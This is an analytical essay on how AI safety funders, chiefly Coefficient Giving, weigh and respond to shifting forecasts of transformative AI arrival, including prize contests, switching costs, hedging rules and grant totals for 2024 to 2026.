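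Beckstead explained that the fund wanted large changes because they would have much clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. Fewer people aimed for them, too. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a 20% chance by 2043 implies a median about 63 years away. To reach the upper threshold, an entrant had to cut that to about 24 years. Someone who persuaded the fund that the median was 40 years away would have raised the probability to only 30% and missed the $500,000.

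The 10% and 45% thresholds show which changes the fund was sure would matter, but smaller changes might still have affected particular grants. The fund set the thresholds partly to make judging easier, and it also promised at least $50,000 each to the three most informative analyses, with no threshold to meet.

The Future Fund expected better answers to change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, so its prizes were cheap for the information they might have produced. If the amount was $200 million and results were proportional to money, a $500,000 prize would have paid for itself by improving those results by 0.25%. Ord and Kokotajlo now both put the chance of reaching their own milestones by 2043 above 50%, which is past the fund's upper threshold, though the milestones differ.

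FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest's December deadline. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. Open Philanthropy (2022), as Coefficient Giving was then called, promised a contest of its own, partly so that entrants would not have wasted their work.

That contest opened in March 2023. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that could influence the funder's views on the risk of catastrophe and, again, the probability of AGI by 2043. The prizes were much smaller. Open Philanthropy (2023) planned to divide $225,000 among six winners.

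*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The contest attracted 135 entries. Judging by the titles, only one winning essay was mainly about timing, and most of the others were about how dangerous AI would be. In the essay on timing, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI in the next 30 years. In one of the essays on danger, David Wheaton put the chance that AI would become deceptively aligned by default at less than 1%.

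Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for a tournament on existential risk, and considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The contest's judges accepted that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and they liked some essays whose conclusions they rejected. Schukraft doesn't mention any grant that the contest changed. The contest showed that a funder can get a lot of criticism of its views for $225,000, but it didn't show how much that criticism improved the funder's decisions.

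### Does timeline research deserve funding?

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, doubted that more research on timelines would help much. In *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022), he granted that the subject was important but thought researchers had already done the most valuable part, establishing that AGI this century is a serious possibility. Surveys of experts and a book by Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, had made that case. A slightly better survey would probably not persuade anyone who still doubted it.

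Brundage also thought that advance knowledge is less useful than it sounds. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, because they knew what OpenAI and other companies were working on. This didn't help them prepare much, since they still had to analyse each system's risks when it appeared, coordinate with other organisations, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

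The most important objection for funders is that most of the necessary work is the same on any reasonable timeline. Brundage's list of this work included better risk assessment, cooperation between AI companies, serious regulation, and getting capable, well-intentioned people into companies and governments. He accepted that the right actions would differ between a one-year and a hundred-year timeline, but thought they would not differ much within a narrower range. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped.

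A commenter replied that some projects, such as backing an AI company, investing in chip production, or spending heavily on American politics, could use up nearly all of the effective altruism community's money. For such projects, a doubled chance of AGI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on the same result. The commenter added that the arrival discount also applies to slow projects in other fields, such as a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect.

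Brundage partly agreed, and said a rewritten version would probably mention these projects as a prominent counterexample. He still thought backing a preferred AI company could make sense on longer timelines, because the company could shape norms and public attitudes. He has since changed his mind about forecasting for a different reason. He concluded that most policymakers will act only if they think a problem is urgent, and that somebody has to explain credibly why it is.

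Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, made a similar complaint in 2025 in *Enough about AI timelines*. Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They seemed to think that work is worthwhile only if they finish it before the median date. But most projects do some good before they are finished, and AI may well arrive after the median. Elmore's complaint is about the misuse of forecasts, and a funder can misuse them in the same way by rejecting every grant whose results would come after its median date.

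tlevin, the Coefficient Giving staff member who later wrote *Timelines to what?*, agreed that people plan too much around a median year. But tlevin strongly disagreed that we already know enough, and listed decisions that depend on when people will make the most important choices about transformative AI.

| What a better forecast would tell us | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Whether the current US administration will make those choices | Political strategy |
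| Whether the people making them will remember what others said in 2025 | Public communication, compared with research and capacity-building |
| Whether the choices are too close for people to take time out | Graduate school and other long training |
| Whether the choices will come within the next few years | When philanthropists should spend |
| Whether the most transformative models will resemble today's | The value of technical safety research |

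Several of these have sharp cutoffs. For example, the next presidential term begins in January 2029, and another commenter pointed out that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party should lean towards Republicans if the important decisions will come before then. A new forecast that shifts much of the probability across that date can be worth a lot to that person, even if the median moves by only a year. Moving the median from 2036 to 2034 would matter less to them.

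Other commenters described decisions without such cutoffs. David Manheim thought that if society faces mass unemployment or an existential risk, it needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice about AI, thought that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans, but that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month. Todd's advice fits Cook's results, in which large corrections were worth a good deal and small ones almost nothing.

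Michael Dickens, whose spending models also depend on timelines, doubted that forecasters could deliver much confidence. People therefore need a plan that works even if their forecast is wrong, and Dickens thought that slowing AI down, ideally by treaty, would work in the most scenarios. A funder may also value certainty highly but have no way to get it. The foundation with three plans would value certainty at 1.5, but if the best available study can move its estimate by only ten points from an even split, it should not buy the study.

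Another commenter thought that researchers were asking the wrong question. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* rest on a few assumptions, including whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, and refining the other inputs barely changes the result. Research on these assumptions could be worth more to a funder than research on dates. If AI can improve itself this way, transformative AI may arrive sooner, which would change p(t) in the expected value formula. There may also be less time to use AI systems for safety work before they become dangerous, which would change v(a, t).

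tlevin also valued forecasts for drawing the attention of governments and other people who don't follow AI closely. Elmore replied that timelines cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. If tlevin is right, this is a good reason to fund forecasts, but it has nothing to do with the value of information to the funder. A funder who pays for a forecast in order to persuade officials should compare it with other ways of persuading them, such as demonstrations of what current models can do.

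### What funders are buying

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) estimates that funders associated with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, could not find decisions that this money had demonstrably improved, and thought that people enjoy forecasting so much that they mistake it for useful work.

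FRI's chief executive replied that much of the evidence is confidential because it concerns advice to AI companies and governments. The evidence is therefore hard for anyone except FRI's funders to judge. But the reply included one public example. Participants in FRI's existential risk tournament had predicted that AI would soon do about as well as possible on most existing tests of its abilities. The tournament also showed that progress on those tests would not settle people's disagreements about AI's effects. According to FRI, this helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests. So the forecasts changed what a funder paid for, but they were about which evidence would be informative, not when transformative AI would arrive.

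The chief executive also admitted that typical experts and experienced forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI has yet to identify whose forecasts deserve trust. AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. If so, funders should be reluctant to pay today's prices for forecasts they won't need for another year or two.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI. The closed fund had supported forecasting platforms, tournaments and research on methods across many subjects, so its closure is weak evidence of how much Coefficient Giving values research on AI timelines.

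Later that year the same funder announced a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of the new grant, after roughly $25 million in earlier grants since 2022.

Only part of the $68 million pays for timeline forecasts. Coefficient Giving says Epoch will roughly triple its capacity, expand its testing of AI models and its data collection, and start new programmes on the economics of AI. One of the earlier grants paid $2.7 million for a public tracker of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes a set of research-level mathematics problems for testing new models and an economic model for exploring the effects of automation. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes polls and interviews about how people use AI. Some of this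 work improves forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but much of it would be useful even if everyone agreed on the date.

Even so, the grant would only have to improve Coefficient Giving's other decisions slightly to pay for itself. One year's share is about 2% of the $1 billion that the funder expects to commit in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building. If results are proportional to money, Epoch's work would have to make those grants about 2% more effective. At η = 0.3, an improvement of only 0.7% would be enough. That is about a fifteenth of the most that an undecided funder could gain in Cook's model by learning which of the two forecasts was right. Smaller funders can use Epoch's published work for free, so they have little reason to commission their own forecasts unless they face a decision that the public ones don't address.

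## How should a funder respond when forecasts keep moving?

Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive can change several times during a three-year grant. A funder that reacts to every change wastes money on switching, but one that ignores them all may fund the wrong work.

### How the forecasts have moved

The expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Only five years of that drop came from time passing, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier. In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk recorded a median of 2040, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after 2072.

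AI researchers' forecasts moved in the same direction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had presented at leading AI conferences, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though the range covering 80% of the probability still ran from years to centuries.

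Kokotajlo's forecast moved later after 2023, when his median for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they then considered most likely, but their medians were already somewhat later. Progress in 2025 also disappointed some people who had expected a leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that by August AI might complete half of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Instead, the length of task that AI could handle doubled about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without a very large jump.

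In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

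Less than three months later, they sharply shortened their timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported similar changes that month. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

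### What changed in November?

The biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's revision was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR studied only Anthropic, but had unusual access to the company's internal evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main finding that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

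Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. They then extrapolated from the new figure in several ways. Most of these extrapolations put the superhuman researcher in 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, was based on how much faster employees said AI made their work.

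An outside funder can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. A funder should count each study once, even if several forecasters cite it.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that an expert panel run by FRI gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. But the panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings.

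Suppose a funder gives the AI Futures Project's forecast a quarter of the weight in its own. If that forecast's probability of transformative AI by the end of 2028 rises from 28% to 68%, and nothing else changes, the funder's probability rises by ten percentage points. In Cook's model, small changes of belief gained a funder almost nothing, so a large revision by one group may call for only a modest response. The funder should adjust further if METR's findings also persuade it to trust the AI Futures Project more.

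### Will the next revision also be shorter?

Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experienced forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

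A funder that finds this record convincing should shorten its own timeline now rather than wait for forecasters to shorten theirs. If it puts the chance of transformative AI by 2033 at 30% but is sure that it will say 50% next year, it should say 50% today, because it already believes that the evidence will justify the higher number. After that correction, it has no reason to expect another in the same direction. Following a trend in forecasts is dangerous, since anyone who had assumed that Kokotajlo's dates would keep getting later would have been badly wrong in November.

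The probabilities a funder might hold next year should average to today's, but small moves in one direction can still be more common than moves in the other. For example, a funder whose estimate is 30% might expect an 80% chance of a quiet year that lowers it to 25% and a 20% chance of a breakthrough that raises it to 50%, which still averages to 30%.

Medians can also move later just because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. If it hadn't arrived by January 2029 and there was no other news, that chance would fall to 49%, because the 28% assigned to the earlier years would be ruled out. A funder can plan for this, for example by deciding now which slow projects to expand in 2029 if there is still time for them.

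The same reasoning applies to the budget. If a funder already knows which grants it will want next year, it should start making them now, unless switching will be easier later or it expects to learn something that could change its mind.

### What does switching cost?

Some grants are easy to stop. A four-month fellowship ends by itself, and ending computing credits puts nobody out of work. A multi-year grant is harder to stop because the recipient has hired people on the strength of it. If a funder breaks such a promise, grantees will hesitate to hire or sign leases on the basis of its next one.

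Funding for new organisations is even harder to reverse. They spend much of their early money on recruitment and learning to work together, so a funder that closes one after a year has paid for its slowest period. Abandoned programmes also lose teachers, contacts and reputation, which money can't quickly replace. Ord remembers Allan Dafoe trying to found AI governance as a field about ten years ago, when Ord didn't yet know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A funder that had dropped it after two years could not have built that workforce later at short notice.

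Suppose a funder spends $1 billion a year and moves 20% of it when the forecast changes. If it loses 15% of what it moves to unfinished projects and slow starts, the move costs $30 million. Three such moves in successive years cost $90 million, or 3% of its spending over that period. If those moves send the money to fast work, back to slow work, and then to fast work again, a single move would have produced the same allocation for $30 million instead of $90 million.

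A move can still be worth its cost if the new forecast lasts. Let *a* be how much more good a dollar does in its new use, as a share of what it did before, and let *n* be the number of years the new allocation lasts. Only 85 cents of each moved dollar does useful work in the first year, so moving pays if

a > 0.15 / (n − 0.15)

To justify a change, the new work must be 18% better than the old if the allocation lasts one year, 8% better if it lasts two, and 3% better if it lasts five. Short timelines make late changes harder to justify because fewer years remain to make up for what the change loses.

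Diminishing returns reduce the benefit of moving a large sum. Suppose a funder splits its money evenly between fast and slow work, with η = 0.3, and a new forecast halves the value of slow work. Moving 20% of the budget to fast work raises results by 1.4% in the first year, after the switching loss, and by 2.3% in each later year. If the forecast reverts after one year and the funder moves the money back, the second switching loss cancels almost nine-tenths of the first-year gain. If the new forecast was wrong all along, the same two moves reduce results by 2.5% in the first year and 0.9% in the second.

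Funders can change their mix with less disruption by directing new money. If this funder's budget grows by a quarter and all the growth goes to fast work, the fast share rises from 50% to 60% without cancelling any grants. Funders can also shift money when grants come up for renewal. With three-year grants and staggered start dates, that is about a third of the budget each year. The funder can also decide in advance how large a change in forecasts would prompt a full review, as the Future Fund did when it published thresholds for its prizes.

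### Can a funder start with short timelines and switch later?

Delaney argues that a funder can move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work more easily than the reverse. If transformative AI doesn't come soon, the funder still has time to make a new plan, but not if it comes sooner than expected. Delaney thinks short-timeline work preserves more option value, which is the value of being able to change course later. The exception is work that needs many years in sequence, such as building a community.

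The exception covers a lot of what AI safety funders do. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the start of 2038, and a funder spends 2027 to 2030 on fast work before turning to slow work. A two-year project started in 2031 is useful for five years, compared with nine if it had started in 2027. A five-year project is useful for two years instead of six. An eight-year project doesn't finish in time, though it would have been useful for three years if it had started in 2027.

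A movement that grows by 25% a year and starts four years late will also be 59% smaller on any later date than if it had started on time. At 10% growth, it will be 32% smaller.

Delaney's argument holds if fast work helps enough to make up for these losses. Fast work is assumed here to help only if arrival is early, and slow work only if arrival is late. The table shows how much fast work must help in the early case, compared with slow work started now in the late case, for a funder to do better by starting with fast work and switching later.

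| Value slow work keeps if the funder delays it | 20% chance of early arrival | 50% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 times as good | 0.1 times as good |
| 40% | 2.4 times as good | 0.6 times as good |
| None | 4 times as good | As good |

The second row roughly describes the movement that grows by 25% a year. With a one-in-five chance of early arrival, a funder should start building that movement now unless fast work would do at least 2.4 times as much good. With an even chance, the funder can usually put off building it. Delaney is right about most short projects at either probability.

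The table also assumes that the funder does switch. But transformative AI may seem two or three years away for a long time, and each new forecast can become a reason to put off slow work again. A funder that rejected a four-year project in 2023 because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 would be close to having results now if it had funded the project. Ord had similar doubts about writing *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but the book came out in time to bring people into the field.

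A funder can avoid the all-or-nothing choice by keeping slow programmes open at a small scale. Suppose that rebuilding a closed programme in three years would cost $10 million more than expanding one that had stayed open, and that a skeleton staff costs $1 million a year. Keeping the programme open would then cost $3 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of wanting it back is above 30%. This calculation supports paying to keep a programme's scarce leaders and contacts while forecast timelines are short, and cutting activities that someone else could restart easily.

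### Expected value, regret and hedging

A funder can respond to uncertainty by maximising expected value, minimising regret, or hedging. These rules give different answers for the foundation that had to choose between a sprint, a balanced plan and a slow build. The sprint scored 10 on short timelines and 4 on long ones, the balanced plan scored 8 and 7, and the slow build scored 3 and 8. Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available on the timeline that turns out to be true.

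| Plan | Regret if timelines are short | Regret if timelines are long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow build | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A funder that minimises its largest possible regret chooses the balanced plan, whatever the forecast. This avoids the cost of switching plans but ignores new evidence about timelines. If the chance of short timelines rises to 80%, the sprint has an expected value of 8.8 and the balanced plan 7.8, so the funder gives up 11% of the achievable expected value by staying with the balanced plan.

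Another odd property of the regret rule is that a funder's choice can change when someone proposes a plan it has no intention of choosing. Suppose a fourth plan scores 0 on short timelines and 15 on long ones. The balanced plan's largest regret rises to 8, while the slow build's stays at 7. A funder that minimises regret would now switch from the balanced plan to the slow build, even though neither plan has changed.

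In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord says that minimising regret is a common mistake in responding to timelines, because it leads people to avoid slow projects that AI might make obsolete. The chance that AI arrives early might reduce a five-year project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but a much larger benefit would outweigh that loss.

People who reason this way often count only one kind of regret. Suppose a slow project does 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, while a fast project does 1 unit either way. Choosing the slow project leads to a regret of 1 if AI arrives early, and choosing the fast project leads to a regret of 9 if it arrives late. The formal rule therefore favours the slow project, as Ord does. The people Ord criticises overlook the second regret, probably because nobody blames a funder for a movement it never started.

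Hedging means giving up some expected value to do better in a case that would otherwise go badly. If the chance of short timelines is 70%, the sprint's expected value is 8.2 and the balanced plan's is 7.7. A funder that chooses the balanced plan gives up 6% of the expected value but scores 7 instead of 4 if timelines are long. Many mixed budgets give up no expected value, because diminishing returns already favour spreading the money.

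A balanced plan can leave a funder more ways to change course, which is a better reason to hedge than uncertainty about the probability itself. Scores for a single fixed plan don't include this flexibility. Uncertainty alone doesn't automatically justify a hedge, because a funder who gives 50% and 90% equal weight still has an average of 70%, at which the sprint is best. Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or in more than ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan, which is quick to make, and earthworks to divert the lava, which take too long to help with an early eruption. Preparing only one would leave the town exposed to a danger that experts consider credible.

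A robust allocation does fairly well on every credible timeline. The balanced plan is one example. A funder can keep it without losing anything as their estimated probability of short timelines moves between 20% and 60%.

Cook used the version of the spending model that varied nearly all its inputs at once to look for robust spending schedules. Investment returns also varied, so the funder's capital could shrink. Among schedules that changed rate only in 2030, the best spent about 8% of capital a year before then and about 6% a year afterwards, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The results come from few random samples and depend on Cook's guesses about the range of each input.

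These schedules are fixed once they begin, even if there is news that would justify a change. A funder that reviews its plan every year could reasonably start closer to the rate its own forecast supports, as long as it can slow down later. So 8% is a useful comparison for a funder with no firm view on timelines, but a poor guide for one that already has strong evidence of early arrival.

### Why funders can specialise

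Diminishing returns depend on what the whole field spends on each kind of work. If two foundations have $500 million each, and one funds only fast work while the other funds only slow work, the field gets the same mix as if both had split their money evenly. A foundation that specializes needs experts in only one area, and its grantees can trust it not to leave when a forecast changes.

Specialisation can make the field easier to adjust. When timelines shorten, donors who haven't yet committed their money can give more to the foundation that specialises in fast work, while the other keeps its best programmes going. This changes the field's mix of work without either foundation having to dismantle one team and build another. A large funder can do something similar internally, as Coefficient Giving has with its short-timelines team.

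Ord applies the same argument to individuals. He thinks people well placed to achieve something soon should keep working on it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Wiblin summarises Ord's view as saying that the mistake is to act as if one timeline were certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

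Each foundation could publish the AI arrival dates its grants are mainly meant for, and the share of its budget for each, so that specialists don't all choose the same period. A funder that supplies most of the field's money has less freedom to specialize, because few others could fill the gaps it leaves. It also needs someone outside its specialist teams to divide the budget among them, because each team has an interest in believing the timeline it works on, whether that is short or extends to the 2040s.

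## What have major funders done as timelines changed?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It began making grants in the field in 2015, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, so its grants cover most of the period in which timelines to transformative AI shortened. It spent fairly little for nine years, then raised its yearly commitments about sixfold in two years, partly because of shorter timelines and partly because it had, and expected, much more money.

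### The 2016 decision

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, published the timeline estimate behind the decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. By transformative AI he meant AI that would change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The estimate drew heavily on long conversations with three fairly junior AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky gave expert surveys less weight because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

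Karnofsky thought that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but with a lower priority. The estimate was modest by today's standards. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a 10% chance within twenty years implies a median about 130 years away, though Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum and his own median may have been much earlier.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should treat a twenty-year window as urgent because philanthropy has often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it helped a field to grow. The chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years also made him more willing to fund technical research. He had previously given weight to the argument that AI would change too much for today's technical work to stay relevant, but that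 argument is weaker if the window might be that short. He had also come across problems that seemed worth working on whenever transformative AI arrives.

Open Philanthropy first responded by committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky wasn't sure it would find any very large grants to make that year.

### Slow growth until 2024

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled $336 million from 2017 to 2024. That is $42 million a year, or 12% of its giving. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024, and that about $25 million went to better tests of what AI agents can do. Longterm Wiki also cites a count of recorded grants that includes only $28 million for technical research that year, so over 40% of the money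 was missing from public records.

Berger thought in hindsight that this spending was too slow. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and its search for an outside expert to run the technical programme had failed. It had also been disappointed with its earlier technical grants and slow to notice that more capable AI was making technical research more useful. These causes don't include a belief that transformative AI was far away, and a funder with shorter timelines and the same vacancies would also have had trouble spending the money well.

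Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The couple had long planned to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they were approaching the rate of spending this requires. They are roughly in their forties, so that plan gives them several decades. Spending faster because of AI would mean going well above the rate the plan requires.

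### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so the grantees will not spend all the money in 2026.

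Six months earlier, in its March letter, Coefficient Giving had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. It wanted to help start organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028, which takes far more staff time per dollar than enlarging existing grants. If it had to choose, it would put that longer-term growth first.

The September post gives two main reasons for going faster. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The head of the AI and biosecurity programmes had also come to expect it sooner, because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth, and personal experience of using AI daily. The second is the need to prepare organisations for new donors' money.

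The post also says that most of Coefficient Giving's work is worth doing even if timelines are long. The funder therefore seems to treat shorter timelines mainly as a reason to do more of its existing work, sooner. It gives no median date and, unlike the Future Fund, sets no threshold for changing its plans.

Coefficient Giving also changed how it makes grants. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. It encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries.

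Decisions became faster too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman wanted to found an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after first talking with him.

It also puts more effort into creating organisations instead of waiting for applications. Through Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, it looks for founders, especially among staff at the leading AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists three sizes of funding under the project, from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. The funder's AI teams had explained in May that, as their timelines shortened, they moved towards designing new projects and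 recruiting people to lead them, because applications were leaving important gaps. They had to close a call for proposals to free up the time.

This is a surprising response to shorter timelines, since a new organisation takes longer to produce results than an established one. It makes sense if the established ones can't do the missing work at all, or if the funder expects far more money to be available than they could use.

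The clearest sign of planning around timelines is Coefficient Giving's team under Claire Zabel, which works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams divide the work by subject and hedge across timelines. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving set a goal of responding faster if timelines are short, but a year later Zabel was still hiring and sorting through possible projects.

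Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund, it gives its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy grants do not depend on companies it partly owns. The Against Malaria Foundation says these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

### Did the mix change as well as the total?

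Technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. If the totals for those years, $168 million and $351 million, include these grants, as their description suggests, the technical share grew from 27% to 45%.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $46 million | $157 million | × 3.4 |
| Security and field-building (the remainder) | $122 million | $194 million | × 1.6 |
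| Total | $168 million | $351 million | × 2.1 |

The funding mix therefore shifted in 2025 in the direction that shorter timelines favour. But the reasons given in the March letter concern what research could achieve: more capable AI had made experiments more informative, and by early 2025 the technical field no longer lacked useful ideas, but was short of money and talent. Part of the increase also made up for the slow spending that Berger regretted. Funding for security and field-building still grew by 59%, so the funder changed the mix mostly through how it allocated new money, and did not cut its slower work overall.

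The mix in 2026 is much less clear. Manifund counted the grants Coefficient Giving had published by 1 November from the two funds that cover most of its AI work.

| Fund | 2025 | 2026, to 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI | 189 grants, $324.3 million | 75 grants, $240.6 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | 43 grants, $85.0 million | 13 grants, $46.3 million |

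These records leave out the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which total about $240 million, as much as everything listed in the AI fund for the year. Counting only the listed grants, the two funds would give $344 million in 2026 at the rate of the first ten months, 16% less than in 2025. The average listed grant grew from $1.8 million to $3.3 million, which fits the funder's account of larger grants, and the missing grants would raise it further.

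Resolution and Redwood alone make up about 23% of a $1 billion total, and both do technical research. The technical share would match 2025's 45% if 28% of the remaining money also went to technical work, but the actual technical share could easily be higher or lower. The records also don't show how much went to theory, because Resolution's grant pays for both theory and experiments.

Changes in field-building are even harder to trace. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it split its capacity-building grants between the two funds in the table. The team and its work stayed the same, according to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*. Anyone who compares either fund with the old programme could therefore mistake the split for a fall in field-building. The funder's totals for 2024 to 2026 also don't list governance separately, so they don't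 show whether its share rose or fell.

### Other funders

Manifund, a platform that makes and hosts grants, has estimated how much other funders give to AI safety. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because some funders give through others.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
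| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The largest increase comes from a new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and took its present form in 2025. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Resilience also covers defences against biological and computer attacks and AI's effects on young people, so not all of the $250 million will go to AI safety as other funders define it.

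Longview directs most of its money by advising wealthy donors on where to give. Its hiring materials, since removed, gave a target of $200 million for 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, plans to give up to $100 million. Both expect to give more than three times as much as in 2025.

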